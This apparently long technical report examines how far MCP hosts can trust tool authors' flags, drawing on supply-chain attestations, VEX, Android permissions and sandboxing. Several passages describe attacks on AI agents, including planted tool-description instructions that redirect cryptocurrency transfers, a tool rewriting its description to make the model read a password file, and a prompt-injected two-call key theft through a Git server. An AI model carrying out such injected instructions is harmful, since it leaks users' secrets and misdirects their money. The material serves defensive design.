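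Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch about 20% of the existing servers whose descriptions later changed. The share drops to about 10% when newcomers are included, because roughly half of the servers with later changes joined after Bharti made the ranking. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry. A weekly sweep would mean about 2,700 checks a day.

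An approval can also be out of date when it is given. Bharti runs a scanner that assesses registry descriptions, and 747 of its 18,543 current verdicts (4%) applied to text that publishers had since replaced. In 379 of those cases, the text had already been replaced when the scanner assessed it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. A host could make the same mistake by asking the user to approve a stored tool list instead of a fresh one.

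The study can't show how often tools change, since Bharti never contacted the servers. If all of a server's tools were rewritten but its registry entry stayed the same, it would be among the three-quarters counted as unchanged.

### New code behind an old definition

Pinning similarly misses changes in a server's behavior that leave the tool definition intact. Suppose the operator of an approved, truly read-only `get_weather` service sells it, and the new owner changes the code so that each call also adds the user to a mailing list. The definition and its hash stay the same, so the host doesn't ask for approval again. OpenAI's daily comparison wouldn't find a difference either. *MCP-38* uses the term "rug pull" for this kind of change after an audit.

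If the server is a package on the user's laptop, the host can pin the package as well as the server's statements about itself, and ask for approval again after an update. A signature on the build can show where the new version came from. With a remote server, the host can pin only the server's statements.

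## What software supply-chain attestations prove

Anyone who installs a software package has to decide how far to believe its publisher's account of it, much as a host does with a flag. An attacker who alters a popular package can reach everyone who installs it, so developers have built tools for checking a package's supply chain, meaning the people, source code and machines that produced it.

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party about a piece of software. One widely used kind records provenance, which means where and how the package was built and from what source.

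### The parts of an attestation

Many of these tools share a format from in-toto, an open-source project. Suppose a build service builds a package from the source code of the server that offers `delete_file`, and attests that it did so. The attestation has four parts.

| Part | Field | Content in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | `subject` | The hash of `file-server-1.4.0.tgz` |
| Type of claim | `predicateType` | Build provenance, version 1 |
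| Claim | `predicate` | The build service, the source repository and the build settings |
| Signature | `signatures` | A signature made with the build service's key |

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches the subject by its hash alone. Renaming the package makes no difference, but if anyone changes a byte of it, the attestation no longer applies. The subject may list hashes from several algorithms, and a match on any one of them is enough. A consumer (whoever uses the package) therefore has to refuse outdated algorithms, because an attacker may be able to construct a second file with the same outdated hash.

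A claim can be, for example, the result of a vulnerability scan, and its type determines how the consumer's software reads it. The signature is on an outer envelope that contains the subject, the claim type and the claim, as JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows. Because the signature covers the subject and the claim together, moving a favourable claim from one package to another invalidates the signature.

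### How a consumer checks one

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for provenance. The chapter of SLSA's *Build* on verification has the consumer first list the build services it recognises, their keys and how far it trusts each one. For every package, the consumer's software then does the following:

1. It checks the signature against the recognised keys.
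2. It computes the package's hash and compares it with the subject.
3. It checks that the claim is of the expected type.
4. It looks up how far the consumer trusts the build service that signed.
5. It compares the claim with what the consumer expects for this package, such as the official source repository and the usual build settings. An unfamiliar setting should cause a failure.

In step 4, the level a build service claims for itself has no effect. For example, SLSA's sample configuration includes a service whose identifier contains a claim to Level 3, the highest build level, but the consumer trusts it only to Level 2.

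The consumer needs a source for the expectations in step 5. It can accept the first version it sees and raise an alert when a later one differs, which resembles pinning a tool definition. A publisher can also announce what to expect, and SLSA then advises some protection against an attacker changing the announcement unilaterally. In the Go programming language, the package's name is the location of its source repository, so the consumer needs no separate announcement.

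All five steps compare one record with another, and none examines what the software does. If the publisher of `delete_file` signed an attestation that the tool is read-only, that attestation could pass every step, just as a correctly signed agent card can make false claims about an agent's abilities. The signature shows only who made the statement. Whether to believe it depends on what the signer knows and would gain from a false statement.

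### Who writes the record

SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance. The levels chapter of SLSA's *Build* defines four levels, which also apply in version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | What it requires | Who could falsify the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | There is no record |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Almost anyone who handles the package |
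| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Someone who interferes with the build, which may be easy |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Someone who controls the build service or finds a serious weakness in it |

Level 1 is close to a self-report. A developer can build the package on a laptop and edit the record afterwards, because the level doesn't require a signature. The record still helps honest developers catch mistakes, such as a release built from code that never reached the official repository.

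At Level 2, the build service writes and signs the record instead of the developer. But the developer's build steps run on that service, and Level 2 doesn't require it to keep its signing credentials out of their reach. A dishonest employee would have to attack the service deliberately, and the risk of losing their job deters some from trying. At Level 3, the build steps can't reach the signing credentials, which removes the opportunity for this attack.

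The evidence improves with each level because the party being judged has less control over it. Even at Level 3, some of the evidence is self-reported, because the build service describes its own work. The consumer has more reason to believe the service than to believe the developer, because the service usually gains nothing from a false record about one customer's package and could lose all its customers over it. According to SLSA, however, Level 3 doesn't cover a compromise of the build service itself, such as by a malicious insider.

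The service's attestation is useful because the service has no stake in the package and could also see how it was built. To vouch reliably for a capability flag, a third party would likewise need to be independent of the tool's author and have some way to find out what the tool does.

### Malicious packages with genuine signatures

In December 2020, the security company FireEye disclosed a backdoor in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product from SolarWinds. Attackers had broken into SolarWinds's build system and installed malware that replaced a source file with an altered one while Orion was being compiled. SolarWinds signed the finished updates as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them.

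The signature was genuine and correctly showed that the updates came from SolarWinds. Provenance might not have helped either, because it would have named the company's official source repository, which didn't contain the backdoor, and the consumer's checks would have passed. The attackers also controlled the build system, which is the case that Level 3 excludes.

A more recent attack defeated provenance itself. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites. Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) records two malicious versions of each affected library. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers did it:

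1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automated job ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges, although nobody had approved it.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded files that the project's automated jobs share to save time.
3. When the project's release job next ran, it loaded the altered files. The attackers' code then read a short-lived identity token from the job's memory and used it to publish packages and sign attestations for them.

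The attestations named the correct build service, repository and release job, so a consumer who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The malware also spread itself to other publishers' packages and reached more than 170 in all.

The security company StepSecurity described the attestations as valid at Level 3. It explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* that provenance identifies the process that built a package but can't show whether that process behaved as intended. SLSA agrees about this limit but disputes the level. Its post says that the provenance built into npm, the package collection that TanStack uses, reaches only Level 2, and that Level 3 isolation would have blocked the altered cache.

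SLSA has an interest in this verdict, since the attack would otherwise count against its highest build level, but the wording of the standard supports it. Level 3 requires that one build can't influence another, even within the same project, and the shared cache allowed that influence. The attestation was the same whichever level people assigned to it, so consumers need their own list of trusted services.

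Level 3 would not have fixed the setting that let a stranger's code run with the project's privileges. On GitHub, developers can reach Level 3 by building with a shared workflow that someone else maintains. The consumer then has to trust whoever controls that workflow instead of trusting each developer.

Both release jobs that published malicious packages ended with the status "failure" because the project's own tests had found a problem, but the packages were already public. Standard provenance-checking tools ignore this status. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published by failed jobs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

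Grafana Labs was one of the affected companies. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that an internal investigation found no access to customers' production systems. Because customers would otherwise have had only the company's word for this, Grafana Labs also hired the security firm Mandiant for an independent audit and gave it access to the logs.

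### Letting someone else repeat the build

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same package, byte for byte. Many builds aren't, because the build tools insert the current time or pack files in an unpredictable order. Once developers remove such differences, anyone with the source can build the package on another machine and compare hashes.

A match between the two builds is good evidence that the published package corresponds to its source, because an attacker would have had to alter both in the same way. A mismatch shows that the builds differed but not why. SLSA recommends this comparison as a complement to provenance. It also describes rebuilders, independent parties that build packages from source on their own machines and publish the results. A consumer who had taken TanStack's libraries from a rebuilder would have avoided the altered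 cache, which existed only in the project's own build process.

A separate rebuild would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor too, since the official source didn't contain it. But Orion's source was private, so only people SolarWinds had given access could have tried. Rebuilding also won't reveal a backdoor that a developer writes into the repository, because every rebuilder will reproduce it exactly.

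SLSA 1.2 partly addresses this problem with a Source Track, which records how each change entered the repository, including whether it met the project's review requirements. A harmful change can still meet those requirements if the reviewers don't catch it.

Rebuilding doesn't require anyone to trust the publisher or the build service, because a sceptic can repeat the work. Similarly, if a reviewer reports how they tested the flags on a local package, someone else can run the same tests on the same package. The results won't match as exactly as hashes do, because people first have to agree on what "read-only" means.

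### VEX statements

Software suppliers also make claims that remove warnings, and these claims resemble MCP's flags more than provenance does. Many suppliers publish a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components. A scanner compares this list with databases of known vulnerabilities and raises a warning for each match. Many warnings are irrelevant, for instance because the product never uses the vulnerable part of a component.

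A supplier can use a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement to give the status of one or more products with respect to one vulnerability. The headline of PortSwigger's *SBOM turns on flashing lights on the dashboard* describes VEX as a way to work out which lights to turn off. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines four statuses.

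| Status | What a consumer who believes it can do | Kind of claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `not_affected` | Dismiss the alert | Relaxing |
| `fixed` | Dismiss the alert for the listed versions | Relaxing |
| `affected` | Follow the recommended remedy | Restricting |
| `under_investigation` | Keep the alert and wait | Restricting |

VEX has no default status, so nothing can be inferred about a product from a missing statement. In practice, the scanner's alert serves as a pessimistic default, which a supplier can remove only by sending a relaxing claim.

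*S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of 14 practitioners from 10 US government agencies. The participants pointed out that the large companies leading the production of VEX statements benefit from showing that vulnerabilities don't affect their products. They also complained that the system relies heavily on trust and involves very few verification steps. Several wanted a public record of statements that turned out to be wrong, so they could learn which suppliers to believe.

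VEX gives a sceptic more to check than an MCP flag does. Anyone who declares a product `not_affected` must give a reason, either one of five standard justifications or an explanation in their own words. If the justification is that the vulnerable component isn't in the product, a consumer can search the package for it. Checking that the product never runs the vulnerable code is much harder. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) stresses that VEX is only a communication format and leaves the analysis to whoever writes the statement.

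A claim that relaxes a check can do harm even when it is true. In *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis*, Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues (2026) tested whether scanners apply a VEX statement only to the product it covers. They built four small applications that all used a library called `lib1`, which in turn used an old version of Log4j with a known vulnerability. Three of the applications also used the vulnerable code directly, while the fourth had no route to it.

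The researchers then gave three scanners a VEX statement that the vulnerability didn't affect `lib1`. Ideally, a scanner would have dropped the alert for the fourth application and kept it for the others. Trivy dropped all four alerts because it applied the statement to every use of Log4j. Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool dropped none, because they were scanning the applications and the statement named only `lib1`.

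The test shows that the consumer's software can apply a correct claim too broadly and hide a real danger. It covered only four purpose-built applications and one vulnerability, so it can't show how often such errors happen. An MCP host could make Trivy's mistake by storing an approval under a tool's name alone. After the user approved a read-only `search` tool on one server, the host would also skip the prompt for another server's `search` tool, which might save every query.

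### The US government's self-attestation form

For a time, the US government required companies that sold it software to report on their own security practices. After the SolarWinds attack, a presidential order of May 2021 called for new guidance on secure development. The White House budget office then told agencies to have their software vendors state that they followed the guidance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The White House approved a common form for these statements in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

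The attestation form was more credible than an MCP flag because it came from an identified company that wanted a contract, and knowingly making a false statement to the US government can be a crime. But the vendor was describing its own development practices, which are weak evidence that a particular product is safe. A vendor with an undiscovered intruder in its build system, as SolarWinds had, could have signed in good faith.

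The practitioners at the 2024 meeting also doubted that anyone could enforce the requirement. Miller and colleagues report that the underlying framework offered guidelines instead of a checklist, and that participants didn't know which agency had the resources to audit. One participant had seen companies publish their source code to avoid the form. The group welcomed this because everyone could then inspect the code, which is better evidence than the form.

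Vought (2026), the director of the budget office, withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He called the process "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides how much assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form, and they may require vendors to supply an SBOM on request.

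In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner responded on behalf of SAFECode, a software security industry group, that it hadn't found the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the recommended practices. Lipner expected almost any company with a mature security programme to meet the requirements. If so, good vendors could sign with little effort, but careless vendors could sign just as easily. The main thing that could have deterred careless vendors from signing was the risk of punishment, which depended on audits that nobody seemed equipped to carry out.

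### Where the comparison with flags breaks down

Provenance describes where a package came from. The build happens once, and the build service can record all of it. A flag such as `readOnlyHint: true` is a claim about what a tool will do on every future call, with any arguments and in any environment. A reviewer can disprove that claim with one counterexample, but even a thousand harmless test calls don't prove that the next one will be harmless.

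A tool's behavior can also depend on software outside its package. If the tool passes each call to a company's online service, the company can change what the tool does without changing the package on the user's laptop, so the package's hash would still match its attestation.

A remote server gives the client no package to hash, so the client cannot check that an attestation describes the code the server is running. The operator could send a genuine attestation for a well-reviewed package and run something else. About half of the servers in the official registry have a remote address, though some of these may also be available as packages.

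Special hardware could help a client check whether a remote server is running the software described in an attestation. Some processors can sign a hash of the software that a machine has loaded, and the client could compare this with the hash in the attestation. The client would have to trust the processor's maker, and the operator would have to run the server on such a machine. The comparison would still not cover other services that the server calls.

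### An attestation for one tool's flags

For a server that the user installs as a package, somebody other than the author could attest to the flags. Suppose the server that offers `delete_file` also has a tool called `list_files`, which its author declares read-only. An independent laboratory examines the tool and signs the following statement. (The example leaves out the signed envelope and a fixed field that identifies the in-toto format.)

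```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "file-server-1.4.0.tgz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "4c1f..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:tool-flags:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "tool": "list_files",
    "toolDefinition": { "sha256": "b82e..." },
    "flags": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false },
    "meaning": "MCP schema 2026-07-28; log entries allowed",
    "method": "source review; 400 calls with file and network monitoring",
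    "conditions": "local disk only",
    "validUntil": "2027-03-31"
  }
}
```

The two hashes tie the statement to one version of the package and one definition of the tool. If the author rewrites the description or releases version 1.4.1, the statement no longer applies. `meaning` records which interpretation of the flags the laboratory used. `method` allows another laboratory to repeat the work. From `conditions`, the host can tell that the result may not hold if, for example, the folder is on a network drive.

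The host would check the statement much as a consumer checks provenance. It would need a list of laboratories it trusts to judge flags, which could differ from the build services it trusts to record builds. It would then verify the signature, compare both hashes with the package and definition it has, and check the date and conditions. If everything matched, it could run `list_files` without a prompt. Otherwise it would use the pessimistic default.

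The laboratory's statement adds a competent judgment from someone who didn't write the tool, which a signature from the tool's author doesn't provide. The host also no longer has to decide whether to trust a whole server, because it can accept the laboratory's result for `list_files` and keep asking for approval to run `delete_file`.

The laboratory doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. In the earlier example with 1% hostile servers, a tool with a "safe" flag had a 2.7% chance of being harmful, and the host could skip the prompt only below 2%. If the laboratory confirms every correct claim and rejects a share *r* of the false ones, the chance of harm among the confirmed tools is

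0.0199 × (1 − *r*) / (0.0199 × (1 − *r*) + 0.7128).

This falls below 2% once *r* exceeds about 27%. The laboratory could reach 27% by catching about 54% of the false flags on honest authors' tools, even if every hostile author fooled it. But if one harmful call is as bad as 10,000 prompts, the laboratory has to catch 99.6% of all false claims. Such a statement could therefore support skipping prompts for a folder of backed-up drafts at a catch rate far too low for the only copy of a manuscript.

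If tool authors pay for the reviews, a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. Some websites with faulty P3P privacy policies held a TRUSTe certificate, so certification doesn't guarantee that a site's claims are accurate. A public record of each laboratory's mistakes would help, as the practitioners suggested for VEX. Hosts would also need a way to learn that a laboratory had withdrawn a statement, because the signature on it would remain valid.

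The in-toto format allows new types of claim. The in-toto project maintains a set of vetted types and invites developers who need something else to look through its open proposals. A small project called Patchwork has defined a type for recording an AI agent's session, and it attaches each record to the code changes the agent made.

*MCP-38* recommends signing the list of tools an MCP server offers, as one remedy for impersonation and tampering. If the server's author signs the list, the flags in it are still self-reported.

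Stacklok, which runs a curated registry of MCP servers, already checks the signatures and provenance of the servers it lists. In an April 2026 post, its chief executive, Craig McLuckie, proposes that the registry also compare each tool's flags with the source code, which would be closer to the laboratory's review. Customers could then let read-only tools from the registry run automatically, while tools from other sources would keep the pessimistic defaults.

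It is unclear how far Stacklok has gone in comparing the flags with source code. The main text of its post calls this comparison the "natural next step", but the Q&A below it describes the flags in the registry as already verified. Stacklok also sells the software that would act on the flags, so it has a commercial reason to present them as reliable. A customer who wanted better evidence could ask for the results for each tool, with the review method and the package's hash, and have someone else repeat a few of the reviews.

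## Limits enforced from outside the tool

A host that relies on a laboratory's review of `list_files` has to trust the laboratory. It doesn't need anyone's assessment of the tool if the system limits the tool to what its author declared. For example, if the author declares that a server needs to read the project folder, the operating system can give the server read access only to that folder. Any attempt by the server to delete a file then fails. If the author declares less access than the tool needs, the tool breaks, but the user's files are safe.

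The tool's declaration is still an unchecked self-report, but the system makes it true by enforcing it as an upper limit on what the tool can do.

### Android permissions and pledge

The developer of an Android app lists the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest. *DELTA* (2016) explains that an app can reach sensitive functions such as the camera and microphone only through the operating system, and only with the matching permission. The developer of a flashlight app that secretly records conversations must therefore either declare the microphone permission, which the user may notice, or leave it out, in which case the recording fails. Since Android 6, users approve the more sensitive permissions while the app is running. Earlier versions asked them to accept the whole list at installation.

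In OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, a running program declares which abilities it needs by calling `pledge`. After the call `pledge("stdio rpath", NULL)`, the program can read files and use those it already has open. If it tries to create a file or open a network connection, the system normally kills it. The program can give up more abilities in later calls but can't regain any.

`pledge` protects programs that have honest authors but handle dangerous input. If a malformed picture lets an attacker take over an image viewer that has made the call above, the attacker still can't use the viewer to send files over the network. `pledge` doesn't protect against a hostile author, who can leave the call out so that the program keeps all the user's rights. An Android app, by contrast, starts without access to the sensitive functions, so its author gains nothing by leaving out a permission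 declaration.

| Declaration | Author declares nothing | Author declares too little | Author declares too much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android permission | The app can't use the protected function | The undeclared function fails | The app has access it doesn't need |
| `pledge` | The program keeps all the user's rights | The system kills the program | The program keeps rights it doesn't need |
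| `readOnlyHint` | The tool keeps all its access | The tool changes data anyway, perhaps without a prompt | The user may see needless prompts |

Marking a tool read-only with `readOnlyHint` does not change what the tool can access, so an incorrect value causes no failure that would alert the tool's author or user.

### Authors declare more than they need

Enforcement does little to discourage authors from declaring more permissions than they need, because an unused permission never causes an error. *Beyond Google Play* (2018), a comparison of app markets, found that more than 95% of apps in two Chinese markets, 25PP and App China, requested permissions their code didn't use. Apps with unused permissions most often had three of them.

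Developers request permissions their apps don't need for mostly mundane reasons. In *DPerm* (2017), some developers said they had added a permission for a planned feature and then found they didn't need it. In one case, the build software had added the permission automatically because the app used a certain library. Android also showed users groups of permissions instead of individual ones, so an extra permission in a group the app already used made no visible difference. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) adds that developers often request internet, Wi-Fi and network permissions together when they may need only one, and can forget to remove permissions that newer versions of Android have made obsolete.

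*NatiDroid* (2021) found that earlier studies had classed some permissions as unnecessary when the apps did need them, so the 95% may be too high. The developers' own explanations still leave little doubt that declaring unneeded permissions is common. The declaration is therefore a reliable limit, but it often allows more than the app needs. If a note-taking app holds a network permission it doesn't use, the user can't rule out from the declaration that it sends the notes somewhere.

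Authors seem to make the opposite mistake when nothing enforces the declaration. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. The skill's author can list tools that the agent may run without confirmation, but the list doesn't stop the skill from using others. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and found that only 770 listed any tools. Of those lists, 59% left out something the skill's files could do, and 39% included something the skill didn't appear to need. (Some did both.)

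Pandey and colleagues attribute the reversal to the lack of enforcement. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The field is for tools the author wants pre-approved, so an author who leaves out shell commands may only want the agent to keep asking before it runs them. The rate of incomplete lists was 88% in one marketplace and 31% in the other, so the average depends heavily on how many skills came from each. A language model judged what each skill could do, using a scanner built by a company that employs some of the researchers. Nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

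### An outside limit for each flag

A user or host can replace some flags with a limit that holds even if the flag is false.

| Value the author might declare | Outside mechanism | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint: true` | A credential without write rights, or a read-only file mount | The tool discloses what it reads |
| `openWorldHint: false` | Blocked network traffic | A local file contains planted instructions |
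| `destructiveHint: false` | Backups or delayed deletion, which allow recovery | The tool sends an email or leaks a secret |
| `idempotentHint: true` | Almost none | A retry repeats a payment |

A read-only mount lets a program read a folder but not change anything in it. For data held by an online service, the equivalent is a credential that the service accepts only for reading. Neither limit restricts access to other resources, so a server with a read-only mount of the project folder can still change a customer database if it also holds a password for that database.

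Blocking a local tool's network traffic prevents it from fetching web pages or sending files out. The tool's output can still be harmful, because a document the user has already downloaded may contain instructions to the model. The block also covers only one server, so if the confined tool returns a private file to the model, the model can pass the contents to another tool that has network access.

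A rule that a tool may add data but not destroy it is harder to enforce. Withholding permission to delete isn't enough, because a tool that can overwrite files can still replace a manuscript with an empty one. Backups make such losses recoverable. Before each call, the host can copy the folder to a location the tool can't access. An online service can keep deleted files for 30 days, provided the tool's credential doesn't allow it to empty the trash.

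A backup reduces the harm a false `destructiveHint: false` can cause. If losing a folder is as bad as answering 50 approval prompts, the threshold for skipping a prompt is a 2% chance of harm. If restoring the folder takes only as much effort as answering five prompts, the threshold rises to 20%. This applies only to losses that a backup can repair, so it doesn't justify a higher threshold for a tool that could steal the folder's contents.

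No general mechanism can make repeated calls harmless. If a local tool changes only files, the host could restore them from a saved copy before retrying, but this wouldn't reverse a bank transfer. An idempotency key could prevent a second transfer, but only if the tool's author provided for one. Otherwise, the host's only safe course after a lost reply is not to retry the call and to let the user find out what happened.

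### Confining a local server

When a server runs on the user's computer, the host usually starts it and can limit which folders, passwords and network addresses it gets, but many hosts set no limits by default. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *My Credentials, Please* that a local server typically runs with all the user's file permissions, and that approving a tool call doesn't limit which files the server may open.

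One of their cases involves Anthropic's own server for Git, a system that records versions of source code. Its `git_add` tool selects files for the next version, and `git_diff_staged` shows what has been selected. In versions before 2026.1.14, an attacker who had planted text for the model to read could steal a private key in two calls:

1. The model calls `git_add` with a path that leads out of the project folder to the key. The server copies the key's contents into the project's Git database.
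2. The model calls `git_diff_staged`, and the server returns the contents as part of an ordinary reply.

Honest flags wouldn't have prevented this, because `git_diff_staged` only reads and the harm came from a bug its author didn't know about. When Huang and colleagues repeated the attack with the server confined to the project folder and the software it needed, the operating system blocked access to the key. The same confinement would also help if an approved server's code changed later, because the new code couldn't reach files outside those limits.

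*Sandlock* (2026) restricts agent code using features built into Linux and adds only about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Docker, a widely used container system, was roughly 44 times slower in the same test. *Sandlock* also blocked file access and connections outside the permitted range in all ten of its checks, though these tested whether the rules worked as written, not whether a determined attacker could escape.

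Flags describe individual tools, but a sandbox usually confines a whole server. If `delete_file` and `list_files` run in the same process, a sandbox that lets the first delete files also lets the second. To avoid this, a host could run two copies of the server, one with a read-only mount and one with write access, and send each call to the copy that matches the tool's flag. A call to `delete_file` falsely marked as read-only would then go to the read-only copy and fail.

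With that arrangement, `readOnlyHint` would work like an Android permission. The host could accept the flag from an unknown author, because a false claim would give the tool less access than it needs. The host would also have to block the read-only copy's network traffic, since a file mount doesn't stop a tool from changing data elsewhere. The method suits tools that work on files, but it would break a server that keeps shared information in memory, because the two copies wouldn't see each other's changes.

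### What the host controls on a remote server

A host can't sandbox a program running on someone else's machine. Roughly half of registered servers have a remote address, and for those the host can only limit the credentials and data it sends.

A credential is a strong limit if someone other than the tool's operator enforces it. Suppose a company runs a remote server that summarises a user's GitHub projects, and the user gives it a token (a credential issued by GitHub) that allows only reading. GitHub will reject any attempt by the server to delete a project, even if the company is hostile. The company can still keep a copy of everything it reads, so the user should also restrict the token to the projects that need summarising.

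The limit is weaker when the company that runs the server also holds the data. A sales platform can offer customers a read-only login for its MCP server, but enforcement depends on the platform's own software. The login protects the customer from a model's mistakes or a mislabelled tool, provided the login check is separate from the tool's code. It does not protect the customer from the platform, which could alter the records without any tool call.

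### GitHub's read-only mode

GitHub's official MCP server has a read-only mode that shows how a flag and an enforced limit can work together. Users turn it on with the `--read-only` option when running the server locally, or by sending a header when using the remote version. According to GitHub's documentation (2026), the mode takes priority over other settings, so the server leaves out write tools even if the user has requested them by name. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that about 17% of the server's users turn on read-only mode.

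Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) tested a local copy of the GitHub MCP server. In read-only mode, the tool `create_repository` disappeared from the tool list, and a direct request to run it returned an "unknown tool" error. The mode therefore blocked calls to the tool as well as hiding it from the model.

The server's code uses the tools' own `readOnlyHint` values to decide which ones to remove. Following the pessimistic default, it treats a tool without annotations as one that can write. But if a GitHub developer mistakenly marked a tool that can write as read-only, it would remain available. The mode enforces the user's choice but relies on GitHub's labels, which is reasonable for someone who already trusts GitHub to write the server. Classmethod recommends also using a restricted token.

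According to GitHub's January announcement (2026), the server hides tools that an older "classic" token doesn't have permission to use. With a newer fine-grained token, all tools remain visible and GitHub's API, the service that carries out the requests, enforces the permissions. Classic tokens separate reading from writing poorly. For example, the server's documentation lists the same `repo` permission for fetching an automated job's logs and for starting a job. A fine-grained token can permit fetching logs but not starting jobs, and the API will then refuse to start a job regardless of the tool's flag.

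A bug in the server of another company, the database provider Neon, shows why the second limit is worthwhile. According to a developer note reproduced in Glama's *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), the server's code always set the read-only option to `false`, so users who had logged in with read-only permission could still reach tools such as `delete_branch`. The header meant to turn on read-only mode also had no effect. A separate permission check in the database service could have stopped a deletion, provided it did not rely on the same faulty setting.

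### AgentBound's manifests

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest for MCP servers like the one Android apps have. It lists what a server needs, such as reading files, reading environment variables (settings that often include passwords) or making network connections. These needs are chosen from a fixed vocabulary based on Android's permissions and adapted to desktop computers.

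The manifest sets only the general categories of access. The user chooses the specific folders and web addresses when the server starts, and the software runs the server in a Docker container with access to only those. If anyone tries to add access that the manifest doesn't mention, the software stops the server. For a documentation assistant, the user might allow one server to read the source code and write a single file, and another to contact one website.

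The specific folders and addresses a user allows matter because the permission categories alone exclude little. Among 296 popular servers, generated manifests included outgoing network connections for 83.1% and file reading for 74.1%. So at least 57% of the servers had both, which is enough to steal a file if the user allows every folder and address.

Few server authors have written a manifest, so Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate them. A smaller model produced five drafts from each server's code and documentation, and a larger model merged these into one. Generating manifests for all 296 servers in two vocabularies cost about $99.

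The reported accuracy of 80.9% comes from asking the servers' developers. The researchers sent manifests to 96 projects, and 71 didn't reply. Of the 25 that did, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The 80.9% appears to be 17 out of the 21 that reached a decision, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 92%. Developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

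In a more detailed check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 96.5% of the individual capabilities. A typical server needs only a few capabilities, so most of that agreement is on capabilities the server doesn't need, which inflates the figure. The whole manifest was identical for 28 of the 48 servers (58%), which better indicates how often a user could run a server without correcting anything.

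Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. An omission is the safer kind of mistake because it causes a visible failure instead of hidden access. A tendency to omit capabilities would also be the opposite of Android developers' habit of asking for too much. But the counts are hard to reconcile with the paper's precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96, because more omissions than additions should normally make recall the lower of the two, so it is unclear which kind of mistake was more common.

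### What AgentBound blocked

Bühler and colleagues ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container fully stopped eight of the attacks and partly stopped a ninth. A maps server secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's, but the connection failed because the user had allowed only Google's. Another server changed a tool's description after three calls to make the model read a configuration file containing passwords, but the container denied access to the file.

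The remaining five servers did damage without exceeding their permissions. One was a clock server whose tool description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different account. The transfer went through another server that was allowed to make transfers, so it broke no file or network rule. A permission system can't distinguish a payment the user wanted from one an attacker suggested.

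These results probably show the system at its best. The researchers wrote or checked the manifests for the tests, and a tester who knew the purpose of the experiment chose the permissions. An ordinary user might allow access to a whole home folder to avoid further questions.

The container caused little delay. It added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup, depending on the server and the computer. Once the server was running, common operations such as reading a file took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. Users are more likely to notice the effort of choosing folders and addresses, which the study didn't measure.

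### Later systems

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a tool that checks servers for risky capabilities and recommends limits such as read-only mounts. The tool doesn't produce a configuration that users could apply directly. It flagged all nine deliberately vulnerable servers that it ran in a sandbox, but five of them received the same risk score despite having different flaws. This suggests that it may have been reacting to something they shared, such as the JavaScript runtime. The test included no safe servers, so it can't show how often the tool raises false alarms.

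The study that includes the Git attack goes further and works out limits for individual tools. A language model drafts a policy from the way the user starts the server, the tool's parameters and its description. The software then adds any files that the code needs in order to run. To test a suspected flaw, the researchers placed a fake password outside the permitted folders and made three attempts:

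1. They ran the attack without a sandbox, and the reply had to reveal the password.
2. They made a normal call in the sandbox, and it had to succeed.
3. They repeated the attack in the sandbox, and the password had to stay hidden.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases this way, a few of them using evidence other than a password in the reply. A case counted as confirmed only if the sandbox stopped the attack, so the 150 cases don't give a success rate. One working call also doesn't show that the policy permits everything a user might need. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how accurate the inferred limits were.

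Huang, Tang and colleagues suggest adding a field called `fs_scope` to MCP's tool definitions, where a tool's author would declare which files the tool needs to read or write. The host would show this request to the user and enforce whatever the user approved. The author could still request the whole disk, but if the author requested only a single folder, the host would restrict the tool to that folder.

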